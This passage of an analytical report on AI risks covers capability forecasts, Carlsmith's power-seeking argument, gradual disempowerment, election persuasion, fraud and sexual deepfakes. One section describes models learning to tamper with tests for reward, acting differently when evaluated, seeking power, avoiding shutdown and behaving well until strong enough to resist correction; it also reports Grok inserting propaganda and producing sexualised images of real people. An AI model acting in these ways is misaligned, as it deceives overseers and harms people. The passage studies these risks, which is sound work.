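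Forecasters can also overreact to one good model. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after one model reached an estimated 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The November figure was 27 hours, though on a different set of tasks, so her January forecast now looks about right.

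Progress on software tasks may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models by trial and error. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal company data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

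These are good reasons not to equate the 27 hours with 27 hours of work in an actual job. They are weaker objections to the risk argument, because hacking and much of AI research are software work, and a system would need those skills to escape control or improve itself. But research also takes judgment, and the models did badly at that.

The argument about self-improvement depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in a year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must have sped up researchers' labour if it caused the doubling. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved two to three times as fast as before to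 double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries go first, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Naively extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year.

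Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that this will lead to runaway progress. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any acceleration, but the shortage could still limit acceleration later.

A second measurement shows a more dramatic change but is harder to interpret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before further training turns it into an assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures, which are for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own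 code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The bend in the line may be one company catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then released two years of accumulated research at about the time the line bends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability show no matching bend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output. Until somebody settles this, time horizons are the better evidence for the first link.

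### Aims, competition and correction

Researchers have measured the other links much less. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is probably the most careful account of how these links fit together.

Developers train a model by reinforcing whatever behaviour earns a reward, rather than by writing aims into it directly. If a company rewards a model each time its software passes a set of tests, the model might learn to write good software or to tamper with the tests, since both earn the same reward. Developers may not be able to tell which it has learned by observing its behaviour, especially if the model can distinguish being evaluated from real use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this awareness as a precondition of the danger, and models have since shown signs of it.

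Wrong aims can lead to more than ordinary accidents, because a capable planner has a reason to acquire money and computing power and to avoid being switched off. These help with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

Competition discourages companies from adopting safety measures that slow their agents down, especially because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. The recent evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic made its redactions to METR's assessment to avoid helping rival developers. Yet Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data despite a similar concern, and proposed limits on capability that companies would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring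 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his company's curve and said he was eager to collaborate. This is more cooperation than we would expect in a simple race, but a company gives up little by making such proposals until it has to stop.

The weakest step in the argument is the last, that people could not correct the error. Carlsmith himself thinks this is far from certain. AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, people might contain them, and each incident might lead to recalls, new laws or bans. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have mostly avoided human cloning. Correction could fail if misaligned systems behaved well until they were strong enough not to need to, or if capabilities grew faster than institutions could respond. At the pace METR reports, AI systems' time horizons would grow a hundredfold during the two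 years it might take to pass a law. But longer time horizons would not necessarily enable systems to resist shutdown, and companies and governments would have very strong reasons to fix a problem that had already cost them a great deal of money.

### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last two columns of the table show how the final probability changes when the probability of one premise changes by ten percentage points and the other five stay the same.

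| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build attractive versions that have it | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
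| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises.

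Changing the probability of any one premise by ten points has little effect on the answer. Changing all six by ten points in the same direction lowers it to 1.6% or raises it to 12.7% (with the last premise capped at 100%), a nearly eightfold range from differences of opinion that most people would consider small. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

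The table also shows that if evidence of fast progress makes someone certain of the first two premises, their estimate rises to 9.9%, about double the original figure. A higher estimate requires more pessimism about alignment, damage or correction. Fast progress might justify some of that pessimism by leaving less time to learn from mistakes, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

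Yudkowsky has long objected that multiplying steps makes almost anything look unlikely. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so the answer falls as they add steps. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%. People also tend to forget that each step assumes the earlier ones. For example, if one step is that AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, anyone estimating the next step should revise their opinion of how well humanity handles AI. Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so this is only a weak check on whether the number of steps lowered his estimate.

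Carlsmith's multiplication also covers only one route to disaster, power-seeking AI. Even for that route, he calls his figure a lower bound, because someone might deploy a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He leaves out cases where AI helps the wrong people take power, which is one of Amodei's five main worries. If there were three other routes, and all four were independent with a 5% chance each, the total chance of disaster would be about 19%.

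Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite objection to all such numbers, that they are guesses. Carlsmith mostly concedes this. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. The 5% is best read as one careful person's opinion, but breaking it into premises helps show where people disagree. An optimist who accepts all of his other figures but gives 10% to both the third and fifth premises ends up at 0.3%. Carlsmith and that optimist disagree only about whether people can make these systems safe and whether they can recover from a failure.

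### Catastrophe by accumulation

All of this assumes that the catastrophe would be an identifiable event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), calls this the decisive view and traces it to writers such as Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". She also describes an accumulative view, in which smaller harms build up and make one another harder to remedy until they cross a critical threshold. People usually class these smaller harms as AI ethics problems, not existential risks.

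Suppose that deepfakes destroy trust in news, automated fraud weakens confidence in banks, and sudden job losses leave governments short of money and public support. A large cyberattack on the power grid then causes society to collapse, when it would have survived the attack without these earlier problems. The cyberattack would be only the last of many causes, though historians might blame it for the collapse.

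If this view is right, near-term and catastrophic harms overlap, because the same fraud can be a crime today and contribute to a catastrophe later. Work on ordinary harms would then also reduce existential risk.

The weakest step in the accumulative view is the threshold beyond which harm causes collapse. Societies repair damage, so for the view to hold, harm would have to outpace repair for years, across many institutions at once, and the resulting collapse would have to be permanent. Many societies have lost trust, money and order and later recovered them. Nobody has shown where the threshold lies, or that AI is pushing any society towards it, although persistent deterioration in several institutions at once would be a visible warning.

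### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow route to catastrophe in which people could lose their influence without a collapse, a hostile AI or any single leap in capability. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do the work, that need shrinks. A company may replace its managers with AI just to keep up with its rivals, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less to fear from a strike. The effects reinforce one another, because people with less economic power find it harder to win political protection.

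On this argument, job loss, already a familiar worry, could be the first stage of an existential risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. Technical work on alignment would not prevent this, since every system might be doing exactly what its owner wanted. Addressing it would require deciding where to use AI and how to support people who lose their income.

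*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kasirzadeh's, assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while human influence declines. This criticism is fair, because a society with mass poverty and failing institutions might struggle to build chip factories and power stations, which would slow the AI progress that was causing these problems.

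The more serious gap in the argument is that people could lose their economic usefulness without losing power for good. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments court them. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, since they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of them are unresponsive to their people, which supports Kulveit and colleagues, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so economic dependence evidently isn't the only thing that keeps a government answerable. For disempowerment to become permanent, elections, courts and property rights would also have to fail, and people would have to let them fail while they still had the power to object.

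## Election misinformation and what happened in practice

The elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote, were the first large test of one of the most common fears about generative AI. Through 2023 and early 2024, journalists, politicians and AI researchers warned that cheap synthetic text, images and audio would overwhelm the coming votes. Some spoke of a "tech-enabled Armageddon", and Hinton feared that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said that AI was making it worse.

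The predicted wave of AI-generated election misinformation did not arrive. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because American campaigns spent almost nothing on AI-made advertising in 2024, and experiments have since found that chatbots can be very persuasive.

### From a fake to a vote

For a fake to change an election, somebody has to make it and distribute it, and then voters have to see it, believe it and vote differently because of it. Generative AI mainly makes the fake cheaper to produce. If a fake reaches 10% of voters, 20% of those believe it, and 5% of the believers change their vote, it changes 0.1% of all votes. Those percentages stay the same if the cost of making the fake falls from $300 to nothing.

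Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this kind of argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), before most of the elections. They answered three versions of the fear.

| AI would make misinformation... | Their reply | Step where the fear fails |
|---|---|---|
| More plentiful | Most existing misinformation already goes unseen, and people have limited attention | Exposure |
| More convincing | Photoshop could already produce realistic fakes, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets | Exposure and belief |
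| More personal | AI does not make it cheaper to reach people, and targeted political ads have small effects at best | Distribution and belief |

The reply to the concern about quantity is that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in countries with more corruption. If the people who want misinformation can already get as much as they like, increasing the supply would add little to how much is consumed.

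Simon and his co-authors added that honest publishers can also use AI to improve the quality of their content. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. This is a good argument about what people read on average, but a weaker one about a single fake that appears just before polling day.

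The reply about personalisation is now the most outdated. In 2023 the three could say that language models held no direct information about their users, but ChatGPT and Gemini now store such information. The three also set aside as "entirely speculative" the idea that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them. Most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media, so they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere.

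### The elections of 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they checked this prediction against WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024. For each of the 78 cases, they asked whether the maker intended to deceive. If so, they estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor.

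Narayanan and Kapoor found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 election-related uses of AI they studied. For example, Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his voice to read messages he typed. The other 39 cases were deceptive, but four were financial scams. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that anyone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

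In the best-known case, a January 2024 robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The message was prerecorded, so a human impersonator could have made it just as well.

The cost estimates show that people could have made these fakes without AI, but not that they would have. A political party can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that price would put off most pranksters, so some of the 39 may well exist only because of AI.

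*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects counts from several countries. The British and European figures come from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

| Election | What researchers counted | AI content found |
|---|---|---|
| UK general election | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 16 cases |
| European Parliament and French elections | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 11 cases in total |
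| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than 24, about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% were deepfakes |

The Turing Institute found no evidence that AI fakes had meaningfully affected the British or European election results, although people had used them to stir up hatred against politicians. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found that "cheap fakes", such as crudely edited videos, were seven times as common as AI content. This suggests that people spreading misinformation already had good enough tools without AI.

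All of these counts depend on somebody recognising that AI was used. Researchers can miss a very convincing fake, and AI-written text is much harder to identify than a cloned voice. The 78 cases also include only those that reached WIRED's database. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, had 133.

Counting fakes also gives each one equal weight, though one could matter more than all the others. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and his pro-Russian opponent won. Simon and Altay argue that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia probably explain both the recording's spread and the election result. This is plausible, but the recording's own effect is still unclear, so the case is weak evidence for or against fears about generative AI.

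Precautions may have helped too. Tuquero (2024) reports in *'Not the AI election'* that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days of the Biden call, and that sixteen states passed laws on AI. Google and OpenAI also restricted what their chatbots would say about the American election. It is hard to tell how much of the calm was due to these measures.

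Research on ordinary political advertising gives the best reason to expect small effects. In one experiment that Simon and Altay describe, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. If professional advertising hardly influences voters, generative AI is unlikely to influence them by making ads cheaper to produce.

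### Chatbots as persuaders

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can respond to whatever reason a person gives for disagreeing. Simon and Altay accepted that chatbots could change minds, but cited early evidence that chatbots did so by giving people facts, which might make them less effective when the facts did not support their argument.

Later experiments were less reassuring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation mattered much less, as the sceptics had expected. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

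Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of campaign ads in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters about ten points.

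Such changes can affect what people do as well as what they tell researchers. Researchers recruited 14,779 British adults for *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) and had AI models urge them to donate to a political cause or sign a real petition with their name and email address. The models had sizeable effects on behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. These findings are some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, although getting people to sign a petition is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

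Researchers generally paid people to take part in these conversations, which skips the hardest steps, distribution and exposure. But the owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims would have been obvious to most users, but a company might insert claims more subtly, which would be more worrying.

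In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views by covertly arguing with them during everyday use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of this group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

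Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation.

The hidden version failed partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of participants in that group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service to create more openings. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. The mentions also did little when they appeared. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested they would offer the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those expected to offer the fewest, yet their views moved no further. This suggests that passing remarks in everyday chats persuade people less than an argument does.

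The models were persuasive enough. One of the two the researchers used was Claude Sonnet 5, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had found earlier Claude Sonnet models more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

At 21 points per conversation, about 5% of all voters would need to have an openly persuasive conversation to move overall support by one point. Few people seem to seek out such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, users asked for advice on how to vote.

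A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, participants were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train its model to persuade, which Hackenburg and his colleagues found to be more effective. And a model that slanted its answers on many subjects might influence users more than one that promoted a single policy, though outside auditors would have more chances to detect the slant.

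Campaigns can also start conversations by texting people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Most people presumably ignore the messages, but an AI system can talk to everyone who replies, while a campaign that relies on human volunteers soon has too few to keep up. This seems a more likely route to large-scale persuasion than a deepfake or a secretly biased assistant.

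### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI far more in the midterm elections of November 2026 than in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 figure below about $62,000. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the quiet 2024 election about the effects of heavy spending on AI ads. Even $187 million is little by the standards of American politics, since spending on the whole 2024 cycle exceeded $15 billion.

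Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer. Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rules govern AI in politics.

The true share without disclosure is probably higher, because the Wesleyan Media Project may miss convincing AI ads that have no disclaimer. The project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, counts an ad if it has an AI disclaimer, if the press or an advertising tracker has reported AI in it, or if the project's own staff notice and confirm it. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the project had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI by mid-October.

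James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most prominent targets of AI ads. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an ad, viewed millions of times, in which he appears to wear a dress and sing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". Few viewers can have thought the performance was real. The ad worked more like a political cartoon, which can damage a candidate without fooling anyone, so the usual worry that viewers will be deceived doesn't quite fit.

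Talarico won. Republican-affiliated groups had produced about 90% of the AI ads, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. These results don't establish whether the ads had an effect. Without the ads, Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if the ads annoyed people. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology, so later ads may work better.

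In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), experts worry that voters will start to doubt real footage, even if no fake fools them. A politician caught on tape could then dismiss the tape as AI, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Counts of fakes would not capture this harm, because it consists of people disbelieving things that are true. Simon and Altay mention a small German experiment in which people who had seen a deepfake trusted all kinds of media less, even after they learned it was fake. But Simon and Altay found little evidence of such doubt spreading through society, and politicians were denying authentic recordings long before AI.

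Foreign governments also use AI in their influence campaigns. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written social media comments attracted little attention.

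These cases mostly support the sceptics' view that distribution is the hard part. The operators got furthest when they relied on the credibility of a research centre or a news outlet, and did worst with comments that were easy to produce in bulk. But AI can help with credibility too, since it lets a few people write as seven invented journalists at once. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches on its own service, and an official denial shows that a claim spread but doesn't show that voters believed it.

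### Effects too small to detect

The original fear was of an obvious flood of AI misinformation, and the sceptics were right that this did not happen in 2024. A small effect is much harder to rule out. As with the quiet records discussed earlier, a run of normal elections is strong evidence that AI does not regularly decide them, but it provides little evidence about whether AI might occasionally tip a close one.

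Even a careful experiment has trouble measuring effects this small. Velez and his colleagues found that hidden persuasion had a one-point effect, but the margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. Parties have won important elections by less than 3.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of half a point, the researchers would have needed roughly 150,000 people to complete the final survey, nearly sixty times the 2,566 who did.

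That is a lot of people for a chatbot experiment but not for a political campaign. The advertising study with 1.7 million voters was big enough to detect very small effects on turnout. A campaign could do the same with AI by randomly choosing which voters receive its AI-made ads or text conversations, then checking public records to see who voted. Those records don't show whom people voted for, so the campaign would still need surveys to find out whether it had changed anyone's mind.

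## Fraud, sexual deepfakes and harm to chatbot users

The difficulties of reaching people and convincing them held back AI propaganda, which has to sway thousands of voters to change an election. These obstacles are much weaker for crimes against individuals. A fraudster can make a good living from a few victims, and a faked nude photograph can hurt the person in it even if nobody believes it is real. The obstacles hardly apply when a chatbot harms its own users, because those users seek it out.

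### Fraud

Generative AI reduces the human labour needed to hold a conversation, which matters because the most lucrative scams take a lot of work. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes cryptocurrency investment scams in which scammers approach people by text message or on dating apps, pose as experienced investors, show them fake profits on a fake trading platform, and invent taxes and fees when victims try to withdraw their money. Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025.

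Suppose one scam conversation in a thousand ends with somebody losing $1,000. Each conversation is then worth $1 on average, so a gang that pays $2 in labour for each one loses money. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, the gang makes 90 cents per conversation, even if the AI is no more convincing than the people it replaced. Automated messages may therefore do most of their damage by making more people profitable to target.

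Voice cloning and fake video defeat the checks people rely on when a message looks suspicious. A video call used to be a good way to check a doubtful email from the boss. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup joined such a call, saw what appeared to be senior colleagues, and transferred about $25 million to criminals. In "distress" scams, the victim gets a call from someone who sounds like a frightened relative and asks for money at once.

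The FBI's complaint centre has the longest record of what Americans lose to crime online.

| Year | Reported losses | Rise on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses doubled in the three years after ChatGPT's release, but they had already grown two and a half times in the two years before it. Too many other things changed for these figures to show AI's effect on fraud. The pandemic moved much of life online, and cryptocurrency featured in more than half of the 2025 losses. The totals also include other crimes, such as data breaches, though fraud accounts for about 85% of the 2025 figure.

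In 2025 the FBI began to record which complaints involved AI. It counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

| Type of scam | AI-related losses, 2025 | All losses, 2025 | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
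| Business email compromise (fake payment requests) | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

These shares are less informative than they look, because the FBI calls a complaint AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. The count may therefore include a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading" app even if a human typed every message, but it misses one who confided in a language model for months without realising it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't know how far AI was involved. Many victims also never complain, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, says the reported losses are probably only a fraction of the real ones.

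The $893 million in recorded AI-related losses could therefore be higher or lower than AI's marginal effect. Even if AI caused all of those losses, they would account for only about 8% of the $10.6 billion rise in annual losses between 2022 and 2025. The true figure would have to be about six times the recorded one to account for half the rise. That is possible, because victims often don't notice that AI was used, but nobody has shown it.

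The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, against $20,700 for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes each scam twice as profitable, because investment scams involve unusually large losses and make up a larger share of the AI-related complaints. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was about $145,000 for those related to AI and $118,000 for all.

Business email compromise is a better test of AI's effect on fraud than total losses, since criminals who can imitate a chief executive's writing or voice should be very good at it. Reported losses rose only 3% between 2023 and 2025, from $2.95 billion to $3.05 billion. Companies may have improved their defences enough to hide an effect, but these figures don't show an AI-driven surge. Losses to government impersonation did double in 2025, although few of those complaints mentioned AI.

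Early warnings about fraud were about right that criminals would adopt AI, but too strong where they implied that cloning relatives' voices would become a leading source of losses. The US Federal Trade Commission warned about cloned voices in family-emergency calls in March 2023. In 2025, victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams, about 0.025% of all reported losses. Larger effects may still come, according to many forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

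### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

Software needs very little capability to make a sexual deepfake, because it only has to alter a photograph. This takes no reasoning, planning or knowledge of the victim. Since 2022, anyone with a decent home computer has been able to download an image model and adapt it for this purpose, and "nudification" apps let users skip that step. A pause in training more powerful language models would have done almost nothing to stop these tools.

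The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, has published several counts of realistic AI-generated abuse imagery.

| What the foundation counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI imagery | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 | up 154% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,000 in 2024 | 8,029 in 2025 | up 14% |
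| AI videos | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 | 265 times as many |
| AI images | 4,512 in 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | up 40% |

A journalist could use these figures to report growth of 14% or more than 26,000%. The combined count comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), and the count of reports comes from its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Together with the video figures that the Internet Watch Foundation (2026) released in April, these counts imply that AI images fell by about a third in 2025, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, while videos rose sharply.

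The 40% rise reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) thus starts from a low year, and it compares six months of 2026 with a full twelve. At the same pace, the 2026 total would be about 12,600 images, well above the 2024 level too. The problem is clearly growing, though some of the increase in the count may come from better searching, since the foundation can only count images its analysts find and confirm. Where the analysts recorded age and sex, 98% of the images showed girls.

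Surveys can count victims whose images no analyst ever sees. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from research in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. British children can ask a service called Report Remove to block explicit images of themselves. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* puts the number of requests involving images the children believed were fake at 420 in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with older editing software rather than AI.

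The most public episode began in late December 2025, when users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results as public replies, where the victims and people they knew could see them. Extrapolating from a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of those 23,000 may not meet the legal definition of abuse material that the Internet Watch Foundation uses, so the estimate isn't comparable with the foundation's figures.

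Governments reacted within days, with Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocking Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general followed that week. The European Commission opened an investigation later in the month. X first limited image generation to paying customers, which critics described as charging for abuse, and then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Nudification software had existed for years, but Grok put a free tool inside a large social network, where the images already had an audience.

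Later laws and safeguards can make such tools harder to find, but they can't remove models that people have already downloaded. Britain has made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse imagery, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* calls for a ban on nudification apps and for rules requiring companies to build products that cannot produce this material. It also warns that AI coding tools could help offenders run and repair their own websites.

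AI has probably made more difference to sexual deepfakes than to fraud. Before 2022, a teenager who wanted a fake nude of a classmate needed skill with Photoshop and several hours, so presumably few made one. Now it takes one photograph and less than a minute. Synthetic images don't seem to be replacing images of real abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports that AI videos of child sexual abuse often include real, recognisable victims, and that 2025 was the worst year on record for abuse material of all kinds. Police also have to spend time working out whether the child in a realistic image exists and needs rescuing.

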